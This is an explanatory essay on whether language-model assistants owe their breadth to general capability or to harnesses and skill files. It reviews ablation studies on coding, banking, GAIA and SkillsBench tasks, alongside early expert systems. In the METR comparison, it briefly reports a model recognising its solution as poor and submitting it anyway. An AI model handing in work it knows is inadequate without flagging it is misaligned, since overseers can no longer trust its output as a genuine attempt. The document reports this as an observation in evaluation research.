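# Whether broad competence in language models comes from general capability or from hand-built scaffolding for each field

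## The question and the parts of an AI system

What looks to the user like a single AI assistant can now compose a melody, draft a film scene, write a small program and analyse a table of data. These jobs have little in common, since a melody has to sound coherent, a scene has to sound like people talking, a program has to run, and an analysis has to use a statistic that fits the data. Researchers disagree about where this breadth comes from. The company behind the assistant may have written instructions and programs for each field, the neural network inside it may have learned each field separately from examples, or the network may have one ability that it uses in all of them.

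Users see only the combined output of a trained model and a lot of ordinary software, so the parts need to be explained before the question.

### The trained model

The central part of the AI system is a language model, a very large mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, repeating these steps to produce text. The function's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and none is labelled as belonging to a particular field, such as music or statistics.

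In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers start from random weights and run the model over an enormous collection of text, which includes novels, screenplays, program code, statistics textbooks and songs in written notation. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that came next, and the loss is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The objective is the same for every field, but that does not guarantee a common skill, because a change that lowers the loss on screenplays may help with nothing else.

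Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning). They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, some process scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that post-training is a removable filter over a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

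People can therefore shape a model's abilities by choosing its training exercises. An assistant that receives no screenwriting instructions when it runs may still be able to write scenes because it was trained on screenwriting exercises. This differs from a hand-built procedure because people choose the exercises and how to score them, but training has to find weights that do well on them.

### The program around the model

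A model's prompt is everything it receives as input when it runs. It usually includes the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, the conversation so far and any relevant documents. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of systems of this kind, note that one model can adapt to instructions, examples and retrieved documents without further training.

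A language model produces only output tokens, so it cannot open a spreadsheet on its own. To do anything beyond producing text, it needs tools, which are separate programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. Guo and colleagues stress that the call is only a proposal. Another program has to check it, carry it out or refuse it, and return the result.

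That other program is the harness. Suppose a user asks for an analysis of hospital waiting times. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, the first rows of the spreadsheet and a list of available tools. The model returns a call to the code interpreter, with code to compute the median wait on each ward. The harness checks that it is allowed to run the code, runs it, and gets an error because the dates are in two formats. It adds the error message to the prompt and calls the model again. The model returns corrected code. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

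Guo and colleagues write the whole system, which they call an agent, as a pair ⟨*M*, *H*⟩ of model and harness, and they divide *H* into six parts:

- an interface that turns events outside into something the model can read
- a manager that decides what goes into the prompt
- the control loop
- an interface that turns the model's output into actions
- a store for files and progress
- a layer for checks and permissions

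Nothing in that list is about medians or hospitals. A developer could also fix the order of work in advance, so that the program always cleans the dates, then computes the medians, then draws a chart, and calls the model only to fill in each step. Most practical systems outside programming had used such workflows because they were more reliable, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The strongest models have only recently become good enough to choose the next step themselves.

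The scaffold consists of the harness, the written instructions and the tools. It may include skill files, each a written procedure for one kind of task that the model can load when needed. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that an improvement to a harness does not pass into the model. Removing the harness therefore removes the improvement too, which makes removal a useful experiment.

Some AI systems of the 1970s relied on knowledge that people wrote by hand for each field. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes an expert system of that period as a knowledge base, mostly if–then rules, plus an inference engine that chained the rules together. Infectious-disease specialists at Stanford supplied the medical rules for MYCIN, which advised physicians on antibiotics. To move such a system to another field, somebody had to write new rules. Bill van Melle tried this with fifteen rules about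 faulty car horns from a Pontiac service manual, and *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that MYCIN's diagnostic procedures were general enough to use them. The same chapter prints a session with a toy business adviser that had one rule, about payroll. It could conclude nothing about an inventory problem because nobody had entered a rule for inventory. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Roger Schank encoded knowledge of everyday life in scripts. His restaurant script divides a meal into four scenes, from entering to paying, so that a program reading about a man who ordered a hamburger could infer that he had sat down. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, kept scripts for mundane situations and proposed more general "plans" for novel ones. Schank remarked that a hungry bear following a stored plan for finding food would be using a script rather than planning.

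### Three views of the breadth

Today's assistants also contain hand-written code, and on the scaffold view most of their breadth comes from it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to this view in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. After a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, he pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points. He credited the product's success to this classical code and not to scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, Marcus went further and attributed most of the last few years' progress to things other than scaling, chiefly the harness.

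The leaked file is good evidence that a leading product depends on a lot of conventional programming, but weaker evidence about the source of its breadth. We can't tell from the number of branches how many contain knowledge of a particular field, and code that manages permissions or retries failed calls would be as useful for writing a melody as for writing a program. If scaffolding explains why one assistant can do all four jobs, some part of it must contain knowledge of music and another part knowledge of screenwriting.

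On the patchwork view, a model's broad competence is in its weights, but as a collection of separate skills. Training on enough screenplays produces skill at screenplays, training on enough code produces skill at code, and the two share little. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) supplies the reasoning behind this view. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task by writing in prior knowledge, as the builders of a chess program do, or by adding training data, and neither method necessarily improves the system's ability to generalize. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and responds to a new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game without a hand-written script, but it would fail in situations even a little outside its data.

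Marcus told Greene that in the 1990s he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only examples that ended in the same digit. The networks copied most new numbers with that ending correctly but failed on numbers that ended in the other digit. Marcus holds that current models have the same limit, but that claim goes well beyond what those small networks alone can support.

On the general-capability view, the model has abilities that apply across many fields and carry over to tasks that were not in its training. Chen, Belkin and colleagues take a strong form of this position in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They conclude that by reasonable standards artificial systems now exist "that are generally intelligent" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous). Marcus replies in *Rumors of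 AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of the case rests on benchmarks, which test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system started with and what it has already seen. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping "intelligence" and measuring generality instead, meaning breadth and reliability of performance across many tasks. An assistant that does all four jobs dependably is general by this standard, however it does them, but Chollet would need to know what its training contained before concluding much about its intelligence. Generality in Dhar and colleagues' sense is close to what needs explaining here, and intelligence in Chollet's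 sense is one possible explanation.

The absence of hand-written scripts does not establish general capability. An investigator could read every line of an assistant's scaffold, find nothing about music, and still not know whether the model composes using an ability it also uses for code or a skill it learned from music alone. The inspection would not rule out Chollet's lookup table either, since that also needs no hand-written scripts.

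Broad competence probably often comes from a mixture of general capability and field-specific parts. A model composing music might use a shared ability to follow long instructions, separate knowledge of chord progressions, and a tool that turns notes into sound, relying on each to a degree that varies by task. Even if a strong general factor, meaning a single statistical dimension, accounted for most of the differences between models' scores, models could still have skills specific to one field.

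The views differ in what they predict when somebody changes the system or the task.

| View | Remove the scaffold | Give an unfamiliar task | Increase training in one field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built scaffolds | Competence collapses in the fields the scaffold served | The system fails until people write a new scaffold | Breadth hardly changes |
| Learned patchwork | Most skill in familiar fields remains | Performance falls sharply with distance from the training examples | That field improves and the others stay where they were |
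| General capability | Most skill remains, and the model can improvise some missing procedures | Performance falls moderately, and the model works out a method | Other fields improve as well (transfer) |

Removing the scaffold tests the scaffold view but does little to separate the other two, which differ mainly over unfamiliar tasks and transfer. How much the test shows also depends on which part is removed. An assistant will do worse at long calculations without a code interpreter whichever of the three views is correct, just as a statistician would without a computer. A bare model may also fail at a task it can do only because nobody has prompted it well. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

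### General and domain-specific scaffolds

A scaffold made for one field and a scaffold that serves many fields unchanged have different bearings on the question. People were drawing this distinction in 2024, in the debate around *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on an AI-safety forum. The post defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations, and asked whether language models had it and, if they did not, whether larger models or better scaffolding would supply it. (Its author later moved significantly towards thinking that they could reason generally, after OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on planning puzzles that earlier models had failed.)

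One participant compared a heavily scaffolded model to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war, whose units had drilled so exhaustively that they fought as if they had a strong officer corps, until events departed from what they had rehearsed. Another replied that this objection applied to scaffolds specialised for narrow tasks, whereas a good text editor is a large piece of software that helps with an enormous range of work without containing the answer to any of it. The post's author agreed that success with task-specific scaffolding would be poor evidence of general reasoning, and said they had been thinking mainly of general-purpose scaffolding.

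How much scaffolding a system has is a separate question from how narrow that scaffolding is. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) offers a scale for how much guidance a scaffold gives, from an open instruction through a broad prompt, a list of skills and an executable skill card to a scripted pipeline. A task with only an open instruction tests whether the system can discover a method, while one with a scripted pipeline tests whether it can carry out and adapt someone else's. A high score with a scripted pipeline is still valuable, but much of the credit for the method belongs to the people who wrote the pipeline.

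Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks, using both specialised and general scaffolds. The specialised scaffolds, used for some benchmarks, included one for editing code repositories and one for reproducing the results of research papers. They also ran a single "generalist" scaffold, with general-purpose tools, on both kinds of task and on airline customer service. Earlier work seldom allowed such comparisons, because researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. When the model and the scaffold both change, either could cause a difference in scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore warns that an evaluation can rank deployed systems reliably and still fail to rank the models inside them.

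Developers have practical reasons to want both shared and specialised harnesses. A shared harness gives up some of the gains from specialisation, as *Harness-Zero* notes, while a collection of specialised ones needs a way to choose among them and costs more to run. Specialised harnesses can also do worse outside their own field. In *Build or Adopt?* (2026), a harness custom-built for testing car infotainment systems matched general-purpose ones on prescribed procedures in that field but did worse on other applications.

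If an assistant can write a melody, a scene, a program and an analysis with the same general scaffold, then its knowledge of those fields must come from the model or the tools. The tools have to be examined separately, because a general scaffold can call a program that contains a lot of music theory. It also matters who or what wrote the scaffold. Some recent methods optimise scaffold code automatically, and if a model writes its own procedure for screenplays, that procedure is a domain-specific scaffold that nobody built by hand, and it partly reflects the model's own capability.

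## What the program around the model does and how much it adds

Researchers have studied harnesses most closely in programming, so software repair is their best-documented use. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* benchmark draws its tasks from changes programmers made to existing software. The AI system receives the code from before the change and a description of what is wrong. It solves the task if tests that failed on the old code now pass and tests that passed before still do.

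### One repair, step by step

Suppose the software is a calendar program, and meetings that start at midnight are missing from its weekly view. The harness puts the bug's description into the prompt but leaves out most of the code, which could fill thousands of files, so the model has to look for the fault. Its first output might be a command that searches the project for the word "week". The harness runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and returns a list of matching files. Over the next few steps, the model reads one of those files, finds a comparison that wrongly leaves out midnight, corrects it and runs the tests.

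The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the history at every step. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Max, a strong model, took about 44 steps on an average SWE-Bench Pro repair and read some 770,000 prompt tokens, many of them repeated from earlier steps.

Hu and colleagues also built NanoHarness, a small harness with parts they could switch on separately. One part compresses the history. It moves very long outputs into a file, leaving only the file's location and a short preview in the prompt. If the history still grows too long, it trims older messages and, as a last resort, has a language model write a summary. In the calendar repair, the full test log might disappear from the prompt while the name of the failing test remains.

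A planning tool lets the model keep a to-do list (find the bug, fix it, add a test) with at most one item marked as in progress. The harness copies the list into the prompt and adds a reminder if several rounds pass without an update. The model can also hand part of the work to a subagent, a separate run with an empty history and a limited set of tools. A subagent might read forty files to find every place where the calendar compares times, then return a short report, so that the main run's history includes the report but not the files.

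For these repairs, Hu and colleagues limited the loop to 250 steps or six hours. Changing such a limit can change a model's score even if its ability stays the same. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that 22 of 81 programming runs that hit the time limit had already produced a working solution.

### Minimal and full harnesses

The simplest harness in Hu and colleagues' study, mini-SWE-agent, has the loop and the limits but no to-do list, subagents or compression. Its only tool is a shell, a text interface through which the model can run almost any program on the computer, and the model sends about one command per step. The team behind SWE-bench, an older benchmark of software repairs, uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models rather than whole systems. Vals AI, a company that tests models, also gives them only a shell, so that success depends more on the model than on the harness.

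Even mini-SWE-agent is a harness, though, so experiments that start from it measure what an elaborate program adds to a simple one.

OpenCode and Claude Code are products for working programmers. OpenCode separates planning from building, according to the AI Central newsletter article *The Former Monopoly of Convenience*. After each edit, it also gives the model a list of errors from a language server, a program that analyses source code. Claude Code asks the developer to approve edits. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, describes Claude Code's main agent as a simple loop that can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Claude Code's standing instructions are much more elaborate than those in METR's own harnesses.

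Some of this is useful only for programming, such as the language server and the instructions in NanoHarness for diagnosing a failed build. But the loop, the shell, the to-do list, the compression and the mechanism for starting subagents contain no knowledge of programming, even if they were designed with programmers in mind.

Researchers have since used the same products in other fields. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) ran models in OpenCode, a harness written for code, on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet or preparing slides for a client. The benchmark supplied the job-specific parts: software for spreadsheets and slides, connections to market data and company filings, and a prompt describing them. The best model still failed nearly half of the grading criteria, and bankers judged none of the work ready to send to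 a client, but it was recognisably banking work.

### What each added part is worth

Hu and colleagues compared two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, each ranked from weak to strong. On 300 SWE-Bench Pro repairs, OpenCode's lead shrank as the Qwen models improved, from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points, or eight repairs, with Qwen3.7-Max. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1 and helped the middle models more, but it scored almost the same as mini-SWE-agent with the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complicated harness, or strong enough to manage without one.

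Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ProgramBench, where the model must write a whole program, often tens of thousands of lines long, that behaves like a reference program it can run. Weaker models did no better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, and only the newest, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. The results were similar on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied jobs that involve existing code. Hu and colleagues point out that a typical repair follows a fairly fixed routine and touches only a few functions. Developers may also have trained recent models on such repairs, which would leave less for a harness to add. The samples were small (70 tasks from ProgramBench), so the exact model at which OpenCode starts to help is uncertain.

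To find out which parts were responsible, the researchers added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran the strongest model of each family on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The first row of the table gives the starting scores, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent alone | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| with tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
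| with subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| with general software-engineering subagents | loss | loss |
| with a to-do list | small gain | small gain |
| with skill files | small gain | somewhat larger gain |
| with compression of the history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| with all of these (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

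The two rows on subagents bear most directly on the scaffold view. The general subagents, which had ordinary software project roles such as requirements analysis and architecture design, lowered the score. The specialised ones studied the reference program's behaviour, compared its outputs with the new program's, and reviewed the result before submission, and they gave the largest gain of any single part. Since both kinds used the same mechanism, what people had written into the subagents mattered more than having subagents.

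This is good evidence that task-specific scaffolding can help, but much weaker evidence that it is the source of the competence, because the two models reached 82% and 86% of their Claude Code scores with only a shell.

Records of individual runs give some idea of how the gain came about. When Qwen3.7-Max had to rebuild jq, a data-processing tool, in mini-SWE-agent, it tried out the reference program 133 times and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it made 43 trials and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, it made too few trials in mini-SWE-agent, only 3, and passed 62% of the tests. In NanoHarness it made 45 and passed 75%. Hu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but the specialised subagents also reduced both extremes, too many trials and too few, across all the Qwen runs.

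Compression lowered the scores while cutting prompt tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to requirements and debugging details that disappeared from the history. The runs also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so the models may have stopped before they had finished. To save money, the researchers limited each run to 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. Compression might do better in full-length runs, where an uncompressed history could become too long for the model to read at once.

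Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, obtained a similar result on specialisation with a harness that a model had revised. They had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the instructions and automatic reminders given to another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds, using three tasks that involved making a computer system run faster. The revised instructions sound general. They tell the model to work out what the scoring program rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and keep the best version safe. On a scale from 0 to 1, they raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same family. There was no clear gain on unrelated families.

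### A larger effect on general questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured a much bigger difference outside programming. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models on its two easier levels, with three attempts at each question, in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
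- planner-actor-rater, which gives the model separate roles for dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of the Level 2 questions correctly with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. Averaged over the five models, ReAct made 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt, while the structured scaffolds made fewer, with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Runs with a tool error still produced a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct and more than half the time with the other scaffolds.

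Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The three Claude models fitted this prediction well on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus 4.7 depended on the scaffold most. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly depended on the scaffold at either level, with gaps of 4 and 6 points. Neither model strength nor task difficulty alone explains these results.

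Differences in tools may have caused part of the 28-point gap. ReAct had a web browser that keeps its state from page to page, while the two structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the structured scaffolds' results for Opus were close to each other and far above ReAct's, so most of the gap is between scaffolds with different tools. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and comparing them shows more reliably that the form of the loop can matter a great deal for a weak model. Haiku got only 23% of the Level 1 questions right with planner-then-executor, clearly below its result with planner-actor-rater.

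Starace had also planned to run the models in reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem in writing before answering, but turned it off because the cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes the model plan in writing may help most when the model isn't already doing so. If so, the gaps would be smaller in normal use.

A software defect also crashed some runs. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code while fetching a web page, and the company's published software library could not interpret it. The crashes mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured scaffolds on Level 2. The gap for Opus is 14 points if the crashed runs count as wrong answers and 28 points if they are excluded. Excluding them is reasonable because the defect had nothing to do with the scaffolds' design, but runs in which a page failed to load may have involved harder questions than average.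 A range of 14 to 28 points therefore describes the evidence better than 28 alone.

### Swapping one full harness for another

Researchers comparing mature harnesses have mostly found smaller effects on quality. Lau and colleagues repeated their banking tasks in three of them, OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average scores were 53.0, 53.2 and 52.9 out of 100. With GPT-5.2, they ranged from 54.5 to 56.7, although a task took nearly half an hour in OpenHands and about 16 minutes in OpenCode. If one of the harnesses had contained a useful amount of banking knowledge, its scores should have been clearly higher.

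Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. Bankers normally leave much unsaid when they ask a junior colleague for something. When Lau and colleagues added the missing definitions, conventions and formatting rules to the requests, scores rose significantly. The models evidently had not learned all of this in training, and the general harnesses did not supply it.

The choice of harness can affect token use much more than success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks at a computer terminal. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

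Li, Yang and colleagues tested much longer work, using 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours in which the system had to improve a model, a program or some other technical product. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in the harness from each model's own developer. Each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores over the three attempts varied more. Compared with Claude Code, Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its own developer's harness and 0.046 higher in OpenCode. The three models stayed in the same order throughout. The harness seems to have affected how consistently a model reached a good result more than how good its best result was.

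METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long skilled people need) that the model completes about half the time. Sceptics suspected that METR's plain harnesses were making models look worse than they were, so METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither model did significantly better than in METR's own harnesses. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct harness in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's harness for GPT-5 in 14.5%.

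Some of the product features hindered the models. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Opus in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR notes that people using either product usually check the work as it progresses, whereas its tests run without anyone present.

### Why the effects differ so much

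The results differ partly because the experiments changed different things. OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose all give the model a loop, a way to run code and access to files, so replacing one with another removes nothing essential. Starace changed the tools and the loop together, and Hu and colleagues compared a bare shell with a full product.

The benefit of extra support also depends on the strength of the model, at least on tasks that strong models can already do. Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, had each model build a web service for product searches ten times with extra support and ten times without. Jain calls this support a harness, but it consisted of detailed specifications, examples and test feedback and did not replace the agent loop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol produced a service that passed all 178 acceptance tests in every run, with or without the support. Adding the support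 made each run about seven times as expensive. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 runs of 10 without the support and in all 10 with it. Because Sol passed every test without the support, the experiment could not have detected any benefit to Sol.

That ceiling may help reconcile these results with Starace's failed prediction. A weak model needs support on an easy task that a strong model can do without it. On a hard task, the weak model may be unable to use the support, while the strong one is close enough to success for it to make a difference. Hu and colleagues' contrast between SWE-Bench Pro and ProgramBench fits this account, as do Opus's results on the two levels of GAIA. BankerToolBench fits less easily, because its tasks are hard and the harness still made little difference, but all three harnesses there were full ones.

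micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a blog post, checked the connection with strength across 13 models, using solve rates on software repairs from the finance-software company Ramp. Each model had run both in its developer's harness and in a generic one with only a shell. GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points in the generic harness. Claude Fable 5.2, with the highest general score of the models listed, lost 0.4, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Overall, a model's score on a general index of ability accounted for about 30% of the variation in losses, and the relationship just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Terra and another model, Muse Wonder, had almost the same general score, yet Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points where Terra lost 9.8. Something besides strength must be involved.

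One possible explanation is that a model trained by reinforcement learning inside its developer's own harness may become skilled with that harness's tools and do worse with others. Figures from the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* are suggestive. Moving from a terminal-only scaffold to OpenAI's Codex raised GPT-5.4 from 50.5% to 54.7%, and the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, from 37.4% to 52.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the terminal-only scaffold, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported for it. METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, would have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

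Results on office work give mixed support. In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in four harnesses on 67 multilingual tasks in areas such as contracts, pricing and quality control. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, a gap about as large as Starace's. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better in Hermes, an unrelated harness, than in OpenAI's Codex, and the best model in Codex was GLM-5.2, which OpenAI did not make. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.78 and 0.79 in all four harnesses. Each score is the model's best of three runs, so it is noisier than an average would be.

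Arjmandi tested whether models do better with their developer's own harness, using 80 private programming tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower with Anthropic's harness than with a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher with OpenAI's. Both differences are well within what chance could produce. However, with Anthropic's harness, Opus scored 9.0 points lower on tasks in existing code and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test, but it shows how a near-zero average can hide large opposite effects.

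None of these studies observed how developers trained the models, so the only evidence for the training explanation is the pattern of scores. If that explanation is correct, part of the apparent contribution of a harness is a skill the model learned in training. The skill is fairly narrow, since it consists of knowing how to use one company's tools.

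## Written procedures in screenwriting, medicine and science

General-purpose harnesses contain little about any one field, so people who want an assistant to follow a field's methods usually write those methods down. Some of these instructions are advice for the model to consult, and others set the order of work. They are the closest thing in current systems to Schank's restaurant script. Researchers can run the same model without the instructions and compare the results.

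### How the text reaches the model

Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the harness places before the user's request every time it calls the model. This works well for rules that always apply, such as a limit on which files the model may change, but less well for the methods of particular fields, because the model would have to read advice on screenplays while repairing a spreadsheet.

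Skill files load in stages instead. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. Suppose a hospital's assistant has forty skills and a manager asks it to analyse waiting times. At first the harness puts only each skill's name and a short description into the prompt. When the model selects the skill whose description fits the task, the harness adds the full text of the instructions. These might include the location of a script that repairs the hospital's date formats and a rule to leave out cancelled appointments. The model opens the script only if the task requires it.

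*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills, some repeated across sources. In the downloaded sample, the median instruction file had about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages.

### Tests with and without skills

SkillsBench consists of 87 tasks in eight fields, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, both with the request alone and with human-written skills added. A program checked the results. Contributors had to write skills for a class of problems rather than a specific task, and reviewers rejected any that gave away commands or expected outputs.

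The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Since a system that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also calculated a normalised gain,

*g* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the pass rate without skills and *s* the rate with them. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness went from 51.5% to 67.3%, so *g* is 15.8/48.5, or about 33%. In other words, the skills removed a third of its failures. The average over all combinations was about a quarter.

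| Field | Gain (points) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
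| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think that skills help most in fields whose procedures are rare in the training data. The order of the rows is consistent with this, since developers train models heavily on code and mathematics. But nobody measured how much of each field the training data contained, and the exact order could easily change because one row has only five tasks and another has seven.

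Without the skills, the average pass rate was about a third lower, a much smaller drop than we would expect if competence came from hand-built scaffolding. On a few tasks, the pass rate did collapse. Removing the skills lowered it from 81.5% to zero on a task about detecting intruders in a computer network, and from 94.4% to 1.9% on one about replaying a language model's cache.

Li and colleagues examined the skills behind the ten largest gains and found details such as tested default settings, the right source for a dataset, oddities in its file layout, and the file format that the checking program would accept. A capable newcomer to an office also has to learn such details from someone. Some skills also included ready-made scripts, so part of the gain comes from tools rather than advice.

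The 16.6-point average probably overstates how much skills help on an arbitrary task, because the reviewers dropped candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also did not run a control in which the model received the same amount of irrelevant text.

Skills helped less when a task had many of them or when they were exhaustive. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points and tasks with four or more gained 10, while skills written as exhaustive documentation gained almost nothing (0.7 points). On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the pass rate. In the runs that Li and colleagues inspected, the skill had prescribed a needlessly heavy method, displaced a better one that the model would have used by default, or directed the model to software it could not debug.

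Skills are plain text files that any model can read, but the gain from them also depended on the harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of tasks in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. Skills added 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in their own developers' harnesses.

### Skills that models write themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether models benefit from skills they write themselves, as they should if they already have the procedures in their weights and need only a reminder. Three systems wrote skills for each task and then worked with only those. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills written by people had added 18 to 25 points on the same tasks.

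This suggests that the human-written skills contained something the models could not produce on demand. Some of the self-written skills were confidently wrong, but other failures weaken the evidence because they don't show what the model knew. In some runs the model never opened the skill it had written, and in others it wrote the skill instead of working on the task.

An earlier version of the benchmark gave a milder result. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that human-written skills raised scores on that version by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered them by only 1.3. The difference between versions does not mean that models became worse at writing skills, because the tasks also changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current set of 87 tasks shares only 79 with an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks have new instructions, skills or software.

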